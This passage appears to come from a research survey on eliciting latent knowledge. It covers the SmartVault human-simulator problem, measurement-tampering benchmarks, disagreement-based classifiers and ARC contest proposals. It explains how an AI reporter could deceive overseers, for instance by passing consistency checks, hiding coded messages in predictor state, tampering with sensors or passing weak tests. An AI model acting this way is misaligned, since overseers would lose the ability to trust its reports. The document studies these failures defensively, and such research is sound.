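Crome also uses neutral pairs, which match two answers with a question unrelated to either and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model learns not to favor one for its length or style. Training pushes the difference between their scores toward zero, which is a form of augmentation invariance.

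With a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, Crome reached 87.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, compared with 81.2 percent for standard training and 82.5 percent for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Safety questions improved most, from 74.7 percent with RRM to 87.1 percent with Crome. On a benchmark that alters the wording or format of answers without changing their meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. With a Qwen model, however, Crome scored lower than RRM on hard chat questions, at 61.7 percent against 64.8 percent.

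*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to separate useful from irrelevant information inside the reward model. CausalRM divides the model's internal representation into "causal" and "non-causal" parts. Only the causal part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much unnecessary information it carries. Training also requires that the original representation can be reconstructed from the two parts together.

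A separate network, the adversary, learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the rest of the model, so the rest of the model learns to remove information about preferences from the non-causal part.

On unfamiliar data, CausalRM predicted preferences more accurately than a standard reward model, with 85.6 percent accuracy compared with 83.0 percent for mathematics, and 62.3 percent compared with 59.7 percent for dialogue. Language models trained with CausalRM also answered more unfamiliar mathematics problems correctly, at 89.6 percent compared with 83.1 percent.

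Yang and colleagues tested invariance more directly by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In testing, they added it to 30 percent of each. The standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue, while CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's scores also varied little with the length of mathematical answers.

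### Why persuasiveness is harder to remove

Researchers can measure an answer's length or detect a stock phrase without asking what anyone thinks of the answer, and they can change either one without affecting whether the answer is correct. Some earlier reward models depended on this directly, for example by giving length its own component of the score. Crome and CausalRM do not need a list of features to ignore during training, but Crome needs a list of qualities to reward, and researchers tested CausalRM on features they could name and vary.

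"Whatever would convince a person" is much harder to isolate. In the vault, it includes footage of a diamond on its pedestal, which is accurate in most scenes. A reporter stripped of everything that predicts human belief would also lose most of what predicts whether the diamond is safe. To vary persuasiveness separately, designers would need scenes where the diamond looks equally safe but is actually safe in only some, and they would have to know which ones.

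CausalRM does not solve this problem, because it defines the causal part as information sufficient to predict human preferences. If people always prefer answers with a confident tone, then tone belongs in the causal part. The adversary acts only on the non-causal part, so it would leave tone in the causal part and discourage the model from storing information about it anywhere else.

Crome comes closer to what a truthful reporter needs. When a language model deliberately makes an answer less accurate, the edit determines the label, so the label does not depend on whether the new version would fool a person. But the model must know enough to introduce a real error, so this method cannot provide labels for questions where neither the model nor its overseers know the truth.

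## Collecting cases where people are fooled but the truth is known

To separate the translator from the simulator, designers need scenes that fool viewers but whose outcome somebody knows. They can learn the outcome by opening the vault, but someone must first stage thefts that viewers would miss. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to build such a dataset. For the first two, they described a bad reporter that would fit all the new data and still miss a more sophisticated theft. The third could leave people unable to label the scenes.

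### An operator who stages the theft

In the first strategy, a trusted operator controls the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then answers questions about what happened. The operator knows the camera is showing a false picture because they tampered with it, so the dataset includes hidden thefts with correct labels.

A reporter that copies the viewers fails on these scenes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could discover. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. A viewer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The direct translator gets this scene right, unless the operator has fooled the predictor too.

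But the viewer lacked only the right idea, and could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it. A different reporter could therefore use ordinary human concepts and check all hundred vulnerabilities. It only has to make the best inference it can, since some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, would take any reasoner too long. This reporter can recognize that the operator used vulnerability 9 if the predictor does, and if the predictor misses the tampering, the translator also gets the answer wrong. The operator's scenes therefore give the translator no advantage over this best-inference simulator.

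The 2021 report gives an example of an attack this simulator would miss. In it, actions that look harmless corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. An operator could not deliberately add this attack to the dataset, and anyone who stumbled on it would be as surprised as the viewers.

### Teaching people more

If the gap is in human knowledge, AI assistants might help fill it. They could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. The operator could then stage thefts that rely on the new discoveries and label them correctly. A simulator that reasons only with the old human concepts would get those scenes wrong.

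The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent this by dividing a hard task into parts small enough for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work, because they expected a problem to remain even if they did.

The problem is that scientific explanation might take far more computation to reach the same knowledge as the predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take much more computation to train.

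Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the resources needed to train the predictor. Within that limit, the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter could then make the best inference from this improved human understanding, match every label, and still miss thefts that can be recognized only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge. Whether science is less efficient than gradient descent in this sense is an open question, and Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might refute the counterexample by showing that it is not.

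### A model with no place for the diamond

The third strategy uses gradient descent to improve the human model. In imitative generalization, a system learns to predict how people would forecast events if they adopted a given change to their beliefs. It then searches for the change that produces the most accurate forecasts, with a penalty for changes people consider implausible. An operator who adopted the resulting model could stage and label thefts using knowledge that science would have taken too long to discover.

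This removes the previous bad reporter if the search finds the best model available within the budget. But that model might not contain anything that people recognize as a diamond or a robber, a problem called ontology mismatch. Its users could then predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there, which would leave the designers without labels.

In the familiar example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts, a person thinks in terms of solid objects while the AI system models atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this kind of mismatch is likely. An AI system could also have the opposite mismatch, predicting societies from unfamiliar large-scale principles without ever representing what any individual wants. They worried most about a model whose concepts are a messy collection of useful regularities that people have no words for, and that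 are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours.

The mismatch might not be permanent. They compare the problem to receiving the code that runs a simulation of our universe. Working out the code from scratch might take thousands of years, but people who could watch it running might find how it corresponds to everyday objects much sooner, and the correspondence might seem obvious once they saw it. But nobody has described how to recognize the correct correspondence for an arbitrary model, and a search for any correspondence that fits the available labels could return a human simulator again.

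### Why varied data leaves a stronger simulator

Suppose designers add an invariance requirement to the example with 100 vulnerabilities. One building's camera has 100 vulnerabilities and another's has 20. Operators pick one at random for each theft, and viewers have time to check three. Viewers miss 97 percent of these thefts in the first building and 85 percent in the second. The relation between the viewers' answers and the operators' labels therefore differs between buildings, so the requirement excludes a reporter that copies the viewers. The reporter that checks every vulnerability misses no thefts in either building, so its relation to the labels is as stable as the translator's.

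The same thing happens when people learn more. Thefts based on new discoveries exclude only simulators that lack those discoveries. If people can label an environment correctly, some reporter could get it right by reasoning as they do. So adding environments raises the standard a simulator must meet, but never requires it to read the predictor's knowledge directly.

That still has practical value, because a simulator that must reason like a team of experts is harder to learn than one that only watches the video. Training might therefore find the translator first. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so they turned to regularizers that would favor the translator over equally accurate reporters.

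### Hidden sensors and later outcomes

Designers could keep a sensor in reserve or wait to see what happens, instead of relying on a person's account. A sensor that nobody used to make the original judgment can expose a theft that was hidden from the camera. But as with the inspector discussed earlier, a reporter could learn to predict that sensor's reading instead of the truth.

Research on this problem moved from thought experiments to test datasets in 2023. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. The researchers, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, built four text datasets. Each has a trusted part, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted part, which includes some "fake positives",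 examples whose measurements are all positive although the outcome was bad. A detector has to distinguish fake positives from real ones without seeing true labels for any untrusted example.

One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and code representing a protector and a robber then changes the list. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, and then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive.

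The other datasets contain stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, texts edited according to a list of conditions, and programs that may pass their tests despite being wrong. For example, a function that doubles its first input passes an addition test that checks only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues deliberately left tampering out of the trusted data. Labeling it would require a further measurement, which a capable system might also tamper with, and people might be unable to construct convincing cases that they understood well enough to label. They also acknowledged that training needs feedback soon after an action, perhaps within a week, so outcomes that take years to appear are of little use. Measurements might show whether a power plant is generating electricity or secretly buying it, but they would be much less useful for judging whether unfinished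 research will turn out to be valuable.

A commenter on the forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* went further, arguing that robust, redundant measurements are impossible to build for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. This objection limits where the approach applies, but it is weaker for the diamond, whose presence is a concrete fact that people can check in several ways.

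### Learning from failed tampering

Several measurements help because a thief may fool only some of them. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows which camera to believe.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, where the measurements always agreed. They hoped the probe would learn to detect tampering in general, and so would also flag cases where it had succeeded completely.

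This worked well on the diamond programs and the stories. On the edited texts it beat simple methods but did worse than a probe trained on true labels, and on the faulty programs no technique beat the simplest ones. Neither of those two datasets contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which may explain the difference. The researchers also used fixed examples, so no AI system was learning to avoid the detector. A system trained to avoid it might stop making the visible mistakes the detector depends on.

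The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines an approach that does not depend on failed attempts. Designers would look for an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond in scenes without tampering, then check whether that explanation still applies to a new scene. In an ordinary scene, the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is in the vault. After a hidden theft, the footage would look the same for a different reason. The approach needs no labeled examples of successful deception, but it needs a way to find such explanations inside a large network.

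### Training two classifiers to disagree

Designers often have plenty of scenes without reliable labels. These scenes can still show that the labeled data allows more than one rule.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animals and one that recognizes the backgrounds would both be perfect on the training data. They would disagree on an unlabeled photograph of a cow in the desert, and correctly labeling that one photograph would show which classifier to keep.

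Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. Every head must fit the labeled data, while a second term pushes their predictions apart on unlabeled data:

Minimize Σᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *D*(*f*ᵢ).

*L* is the error of head *f*ᵢ on the labeled data. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. *D* keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head gives the same answer to everything. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would be using the same features.

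In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle. All the labeled images paired zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended task was to recognize the vehicle. When the researchers broke this pairing, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy. The researchers needed only one label to choose the better head when they picked an example on which the heads strongly disagreed.

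On bird photographs, where the background matched the species in all the labeled data, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of independently trained models reached 34.8 percent. Independently trained models tend to learn the same easy feature, so the pressure to disagree made a real difference.

### Finding the coin

Aligned AI, the company where Stuart Armstrong works, developed a related method called concept extrapolation. It is meant to extend a concept learned in one setting to another where the concept's usual signs no longer occur together. In a demonstration of the company's algorithm, ACE, the labeled data contained smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. The color of the bar is much easier to learn than the expression, but ACE separated the two possible rules.

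In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to a platform game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave no further rewards.

ACE collected images from 50 of the new levels and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could then look at one high-scoring image from each function and choose the right function. The agent trained further on the chosen function before the researchers tested it on 50,000 new levels.

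| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did little better than random moves to the right, and in one level it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin, but it still missed it in more than a quarter of levels. The result shows that one human choice can correct a goal. However, the experiment did not include an agent that received true rewards in the new levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure came from the goal and how much from poor play.

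The person's choice was easy because both images were clear and the coin was visible. In the vault, the corresponding image would show a hidden theft, which looks like a scene with no theft. A person choosing from the footage would pick the head that outputs "safe", which is the human simulator.

### How much disagreement to ask for

These methods also rely on an assumption about how often the right rules disagree. DivDis favors independent heads, which disagree on half the examples if one of them answers "yes" half the time. In the vault example, fact and belief differ in only 10 percent of scenes in environment A and 30 percent in environment B, so DivDis would penalize the pair of reporters that the designers want to find.

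*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured this sensitivity on images. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature was right half the time in the unlabeled data, while D-BAT, which rewards outright disagreement, worked best when that feature was always wrong. Moving away from the best proportion lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points.

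Training more heads did not help in their experiments. They also proved that, for *N* unlabeled examples, there can be 2*N* − 1 classifiers that fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of those examples, and are all no better than guessing there. The proof doesn't show that training usually finds such classifiers, but it means that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that any head will beat guessing. If none of the heads is a translator, choosing among them later cannot produce one.

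Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version of ACE that asks for less disagreement. The designer sets a minimum share of unlabeled examples on which the two concepts should differ. For the vault, the method could give each scene a score:

score(*x*) = *P*₁(stolen | *x*) · *P*₂(safe | *x*).

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities from the two heads. If the first head gives a scene a 60 percent chance of being a theft and the second gives it a 70 percent chance of being safe, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With 1,000 scenes and a minimum share of 10 percent, training would make the heads disagree more confidently on only the 100 highest-scoring scenes. The full method does the same for disagreements in the other direction.

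On six datasets where the misleading feature matched every training label, ACE with a minimum of 10 percent did best when the true share was 10 percent. With a minimum of 50 percent, it did best when the true share was at least 50 percent but poorly when it was lower. Designers who do not know how often thieves succeed would have to estimate the share. Daniels and colleagues did this by raising the minimum until the error on held-out data rose sharply, though they describe their cut-off for a sharp rise as somewhat ad hoc.

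Confident disagreement also tends to place the boundary between answers where there are few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favor human concepts because they hypothesize that these concepts correspond to natural groupings in a network's representation. That hypothesis fails when there is an ontology mismatch.

### Choosing a head

Daniels and colleagues then tested ACE and DivDis on the diamond programs and the stories from the tampering benchmark, treating the untrusted examples as unlabeled and ignoring their measurements. The probe trained on conflicting measurements still did best, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. ACE came within one percentage point of the probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. ACE might therefore be useful against a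 system that leaves no failed tampering attempts to train a probe on.

ACE needed no true labels to choose a head in this test, because the researchers assumed that the agent tampers only when the outcome is bad. On that assumption, when the two heads disagree, the one that outputs "no" is tracking the truth. The assumption covers only the agent's own tampering, but some of the benchmark's stories also include another party that tries to make the AI system look unsuccessful. The SmartVault's owner could make a similar assumption and accept a plan only if both heads classified the diamond as safe. This would fail if someone had a motive to make a safe diamond look stolen, or if the heads disagreed about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can fit the labeled data and still differ on any unrelated feature. In a new building, that feature might be the color of the walls.

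Without such an assumption, someone has to open the vault. The methods identify the scenes where an inspection would be most informative, so a few inspections might replace thousands. But the result depends on which thefts are in the unlabeled data. A theft that exploits an ordinary software vulnerability would expose the head that copies viewers, while the translator and the best-inference simulator would both answer "stolen". Separating those two requires a theft beyond human understanding. The predictor could forecast the footage from such a plan without anyone carrying it out, and the heads might disagree about it, but the owner would have to let the plan run to get a true label by inspection.

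## Requiring consistent answers across inputs, interventions and predictors

Nobody can label a theft that humans cannot understand, but designers can check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing its answers across many scenes, and in early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle the counterexamples the center had already listed. The center then described a counterexample to each family of winning ideas.

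Most of these proposals use the predictor's internal state as well as the reporter's answers. They might therefore be able to guarantee honesty, which Friedl and colleagues proved is impossible with feedback based only on a system's behavior.

### Comparing answers across scenes

A human simulator treats each scene separately and gives the answer that would convince a person who saw it, so its answers about different scenes need not agree. Christiano and colleagues imagine two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene may be a simulator.

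Strange correlations are a subtler sign. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault succeeds 1 percent of the time, and another 1 percent of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences read one memory location over and over, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. For those sequences, the predictor assigns a 49 percent probability to tampering, while a person who doesn't know the mechanism assigns it 1 percent.

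The predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe in about half of those scenes. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or it tampered with the sensors, and considers the two equally likely. The reporters' answers then look like this:

| Share of these scenes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault tampered with the sensors | 49% | 25% |
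| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the picture. The translator's answers show no such pattern. In a real vault, one event might make the other less likely, for instance if the vault had the resources for only one, but the simulator would still exaggerate the effect.

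The proposed check turns this into a penalty:

loss = error on labeled questions + λ · implausibility(*p*).

The designers estimate *p* by running the predictor on many scenes, which need no true labels, and asking the reporter the same questions about each. They might ask whether the actions had the suspicious property, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond was safe and whether it looked safe. These four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and *p* records how often each combination occurs. A person, or a model of one, then rates how implausible *p* is, and λ sets the weight of that rating. If the diamond looks safe more often than people would expect, the check penalizes a negative correlation between tampering and safety.

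Christiano and colleagues compare the idea to a result in complexity theory. A weak verifier can check much harder claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the other is asked. A reporter that cannot tell which scenes the check will compare is in a similar position, so answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

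### A simulator that learns to look consistent

A reporter could also learn to pass the check without translating. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for facts that those answers would make suspiciously correlated, and adjust the answers to shift the correlation in the opposite direction.

To know which way to push, it needs to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Running the predictor on many scenes would show this, but the computation required grows with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out that a much smaller model might reveal the same human errors. If the human model has size *N*, a model of size 2*N* might be enough, while the predictor could have size 10¹²*N*. Passing the check would then take the same amount of computation however large the predictor became, and for a large enough predictor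 it would take less than translating.

The adjusted answers might even look more consistent than honest ones, because the reporter can push a correlation past zero. An honest reporter cannot do this, and the person rating its answers has systematic errors in their model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that an untruthful reporter always has some way to pass consistency checks. If it didn't, consistency alone would determine the truth, but choosing between several consistent stories usually takes further assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. They call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give translation a large computational advantage.

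Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A translator's answers might meet this expectation because one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and a strong connection links the two. A simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. A penalty could favor the first kind of reason, but they had no definition of a "reason" that would let them write such a penalty.

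### Small changes in the predictor's state

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter should be continuous, so that its answers change only a little when the world changes a little. The earlier example of the thief's screen illustrates this idea, since the simulator's answer changes between the ninth and tenth attempts although the screen goes up only 1/512 of a second faster. The Alignment Research Center explains that the simulator reasons backward from the footage to the world, and that the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

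Designers cannot measure the distance between two worlds directly, so the simplest version compares the predictor's internal states, *z* and *z*′. If *r*(*z*) is the reporter's answer, one could write the rule as:

Penalize |*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′)| when ‖*z* − *z*′‖ is small.

The rule works best with questions whose answers people expect to change gradually, such as the exact position of an object. It resembles augmentation invariance, but it slightly alters the predictor's state instead of slightly rotating a photograph. Both help only if the alteration is harmless.

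The predictor might describe the world in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but completely changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then have to change abruptly between neighboring states, and a simulator's answers could easily be more continuous.

Designers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but it is unclear whether one exists in general, because the world itself has sudden jumps. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later, and a robber who runs slightly faster may get through a closing door. The center had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

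### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's winning proposal tests the reporter on changes that someone makes inside the predictor. It has four steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene, then picks one question and a different answer to it, such as "What if the diamond had been stolen?"
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
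3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the part that changed.
4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether those answers are plausible.

Suppose the person asks for an edit that adds a theft but leaves the footage unchanged. However complicated the scene is, the person knows the diamond should now be gone, because they chose that answer. The translator's answer will change if the edit alters whatever represents the diamond. The simulator's answer depends only on the actions and the footage, so no edit that leaves both unchanged can change it.

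Testing consistency under interventions requires an edit that changes one fact and leaves unrelated facts as they were. Such an edit is easy to imagine in a Bayes net with a node for the diamond. But a predictor might instead store a long list of claims in some internal language, where each claim's position depends on which others the predictor derived first. The reporter would then have to find the same fact in different places, and a minimal edit would be much harder to define.

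In that situation, a reporter could fake the intervention by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the signal. If the signal looked normal, the reporter would simulate a person watching the footage. If someone had altered the signal, the reporter would treat the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond was stolen", and simulate a person who had seen the footage and accepted that supposition. The search in step 2 would favor the message because writing a short message takes a smaller edit than constructing a believable theft. The reporter's later answers would then satisfy the person, because they come from simulating someone with the same knowledge.

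Adding random noise to the edited state might erase such a message. But a reporter could use a code that survives some noise, and the noise might also damage the information an honest reporter needs.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

Working well with many different predictors is a sign that a reporter is a human simulator rather than a direct translator. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is there, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would mean nothing in a predictor with different nodes. A simulator needs only the actions and the predicted video, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

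Nobody can count these predictors, so the algorithm instead measures how much simpler a predictor could be and still suit the reporter:

penalty = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ′) + ‖ρ‖², where *L*(θ) = *C*(θ, ρ) + ‖θ‖².

Here θ stands for the parameters of the real predictor and ρ for those of the reporter. *C* measures how implausible the reporter's answers look when it is attached to a given predictor. The squared terms roughly measure complexity. Minimizing *L*, starting from the real predictor, gives an alternative predictor θ′.

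This can favor the more complex reporter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real predictor has a complexity of 100, the translator 60 and the simulator 20, and that all the answers look plausible, so *C* is zero. If the simulator works with an alternative predictor of complexity 10, its penalty is 100 − 10 + 20 = 110. If the translator needs an alternative of complexity at least 80, its penalty is 100 − 80 + 60 = 80. The translator's penalty is lower because describing the translator already conveys much of what is in the predictor.

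The simplest alternative predictor might be certain that nothing interesting will ever happen, and almost any reporter would look plausible when attached to it. The measure *C* would therefore also have to test conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be gone if a robber enters.

The counterexample is a reporter that recognizes its own predictor. It stores a description of the predictor and makes one random spot check before each answer. If the check fails, it outputs nonsense, and otherwise it simulates a person. It works with exactly one predictor and needs very little extra computation, so the only significant addition to its penalty is the stored description. With the numbers above, its penalty would be 20 + 100 = 120, and the translator's would still be lower. But if the predictor's complexity were only 30, this reporter's penalty would be 50, while the translator's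 could not fall below its own complexity of 60.

A predictor can be enormous and still be simple to describe. For example, one that modeled the world as atoms could apply the same few laws to every atom. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such a predictor must also specify what the world is like at the start, including everything it knows about human psychology. They doubt that this requirement would rescue the penalty but do not consider the question settled.

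Two contest entries extended the penalty to reporters that designers could easily convert to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could be obfuscated so thoroughly that extracting the part that simulates people would be as hard as training a new simulator.

Other entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last and with its own reporter, and penalizing the difference between each reporter and the next. Translation may be the easiest option for the simplest predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. The center's counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, very different way of modeling the world. Even if the second model has little influence at first, the reporter needs an entirely new method to translate it. Adding a simulator for the new part could be a smaller change to the reporter,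 which would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

### Which reporter is stable depends on what varies

The word "invariant" favors neither reporter until someone says what is changing:

| What changes | What stays the same | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's screen becomes too fast for the camera | The diamond is gone | Keeps answering "No" | Switches from "No" to "Yes" |
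| A thief secretly takes the diamond | The footage | Switches from "Yes" to "No" | Keeps answering "Yes" |
| The predictor's internal concepts | The footage | Gives meaningless answers | Gives the same answers |

Some entrants built on the second row by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to the predictor's state. A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the footage, then describing that world. Its answers then differ between scenes with identical footage, but the differences are unrelated to the diamond.

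### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If a simulator can match every label and pass the consistency checks, neither the labels nor the checks distinguish it from the translator. Training will then tend to find whichever of the two is simpler or faster to run. The same applies to the reporter that recognizes its predictor and the one that reads coded messages, since each is a simulator with a small addition.

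Simplicity seems at first to favor the translator, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing complexity, for example through weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero.

However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that must count the people in a room. Its rule for counting them may be short if the predictor models rigid bodies, but the rule has to bridge more layers of description if the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then fields.

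They made the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain these totals with a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To say whether that object is present, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, whose complexity grows more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator once the patterns are large enough.

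Penalizing computation time is more promising. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But the translator might have to consult many nodes in a predictor with 10¹³ of them, and the training questions might require only easy human inference. Very hard inference may not help either, because both reporters could fail to decode an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than their others, because a clever dataset might contain problems that are slow to solve by human inference but quick to look up in the predictor.

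### How far to trust the counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that preferred the translator. By the end of 2021 they believed several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical difficulties with particular methods, and they did not think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental one. Some of the counterexamples assume predictors with convenient properties, such as being huge but simple to describe. Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

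If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful system without further research, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that fails on unfamiliar scenes will probably fail by simulating people, and so will be too reassuring. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for disagreeing, as DivDis does, because that reward alone might produce a warning.

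Some contest entrants suggested the opposite rule, selecting the reporters that agree with the rest of the group. The Alignment Research Center objected that if training tends to produce simulators, most of the group will be simulators, and the rule will discard any translators.

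## Language models trained to answer falsely in some contexts

Most of the bad reporters described so far are hypothetical. Experimenters can create a small version of the problem by training a language model to answer correctly in one context and falsely in another. They know both the true answer and the answer the model was trained to give, so they can check which one a probe's output matches when the two differ.

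### Alice and Bob

The "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues built in 2023, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, are an early example. The researchers took eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 models in all. Bob's answers follow rules that imitate plausible mistakes, so they are sometimes right:

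| Question | When Bob answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | It is east of Greenwich |
| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right |

In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. The easy and hard questions are the easiest and hardest quarters of each set, ranked by measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum. This setup imitates the situation of designers who can label only questions that people can check, and who expect the model to answer those truthfully.

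Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor and a ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. In the main test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe uses the activations for each question twice, once with each possible answer added to the prompt. It scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap, and recovered 89 percent in a second test where the training and test questions covered every level of difficulty. A plain probe on the prompt alone recovered 68 percent in the main test and 81 percent in the second.

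The correct answers were almost as easy to extract on Bob's hard questions as on Alice's. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. The transferred probes therefore lost accuracy because they extracted the information imperfectly, not because it was missing.

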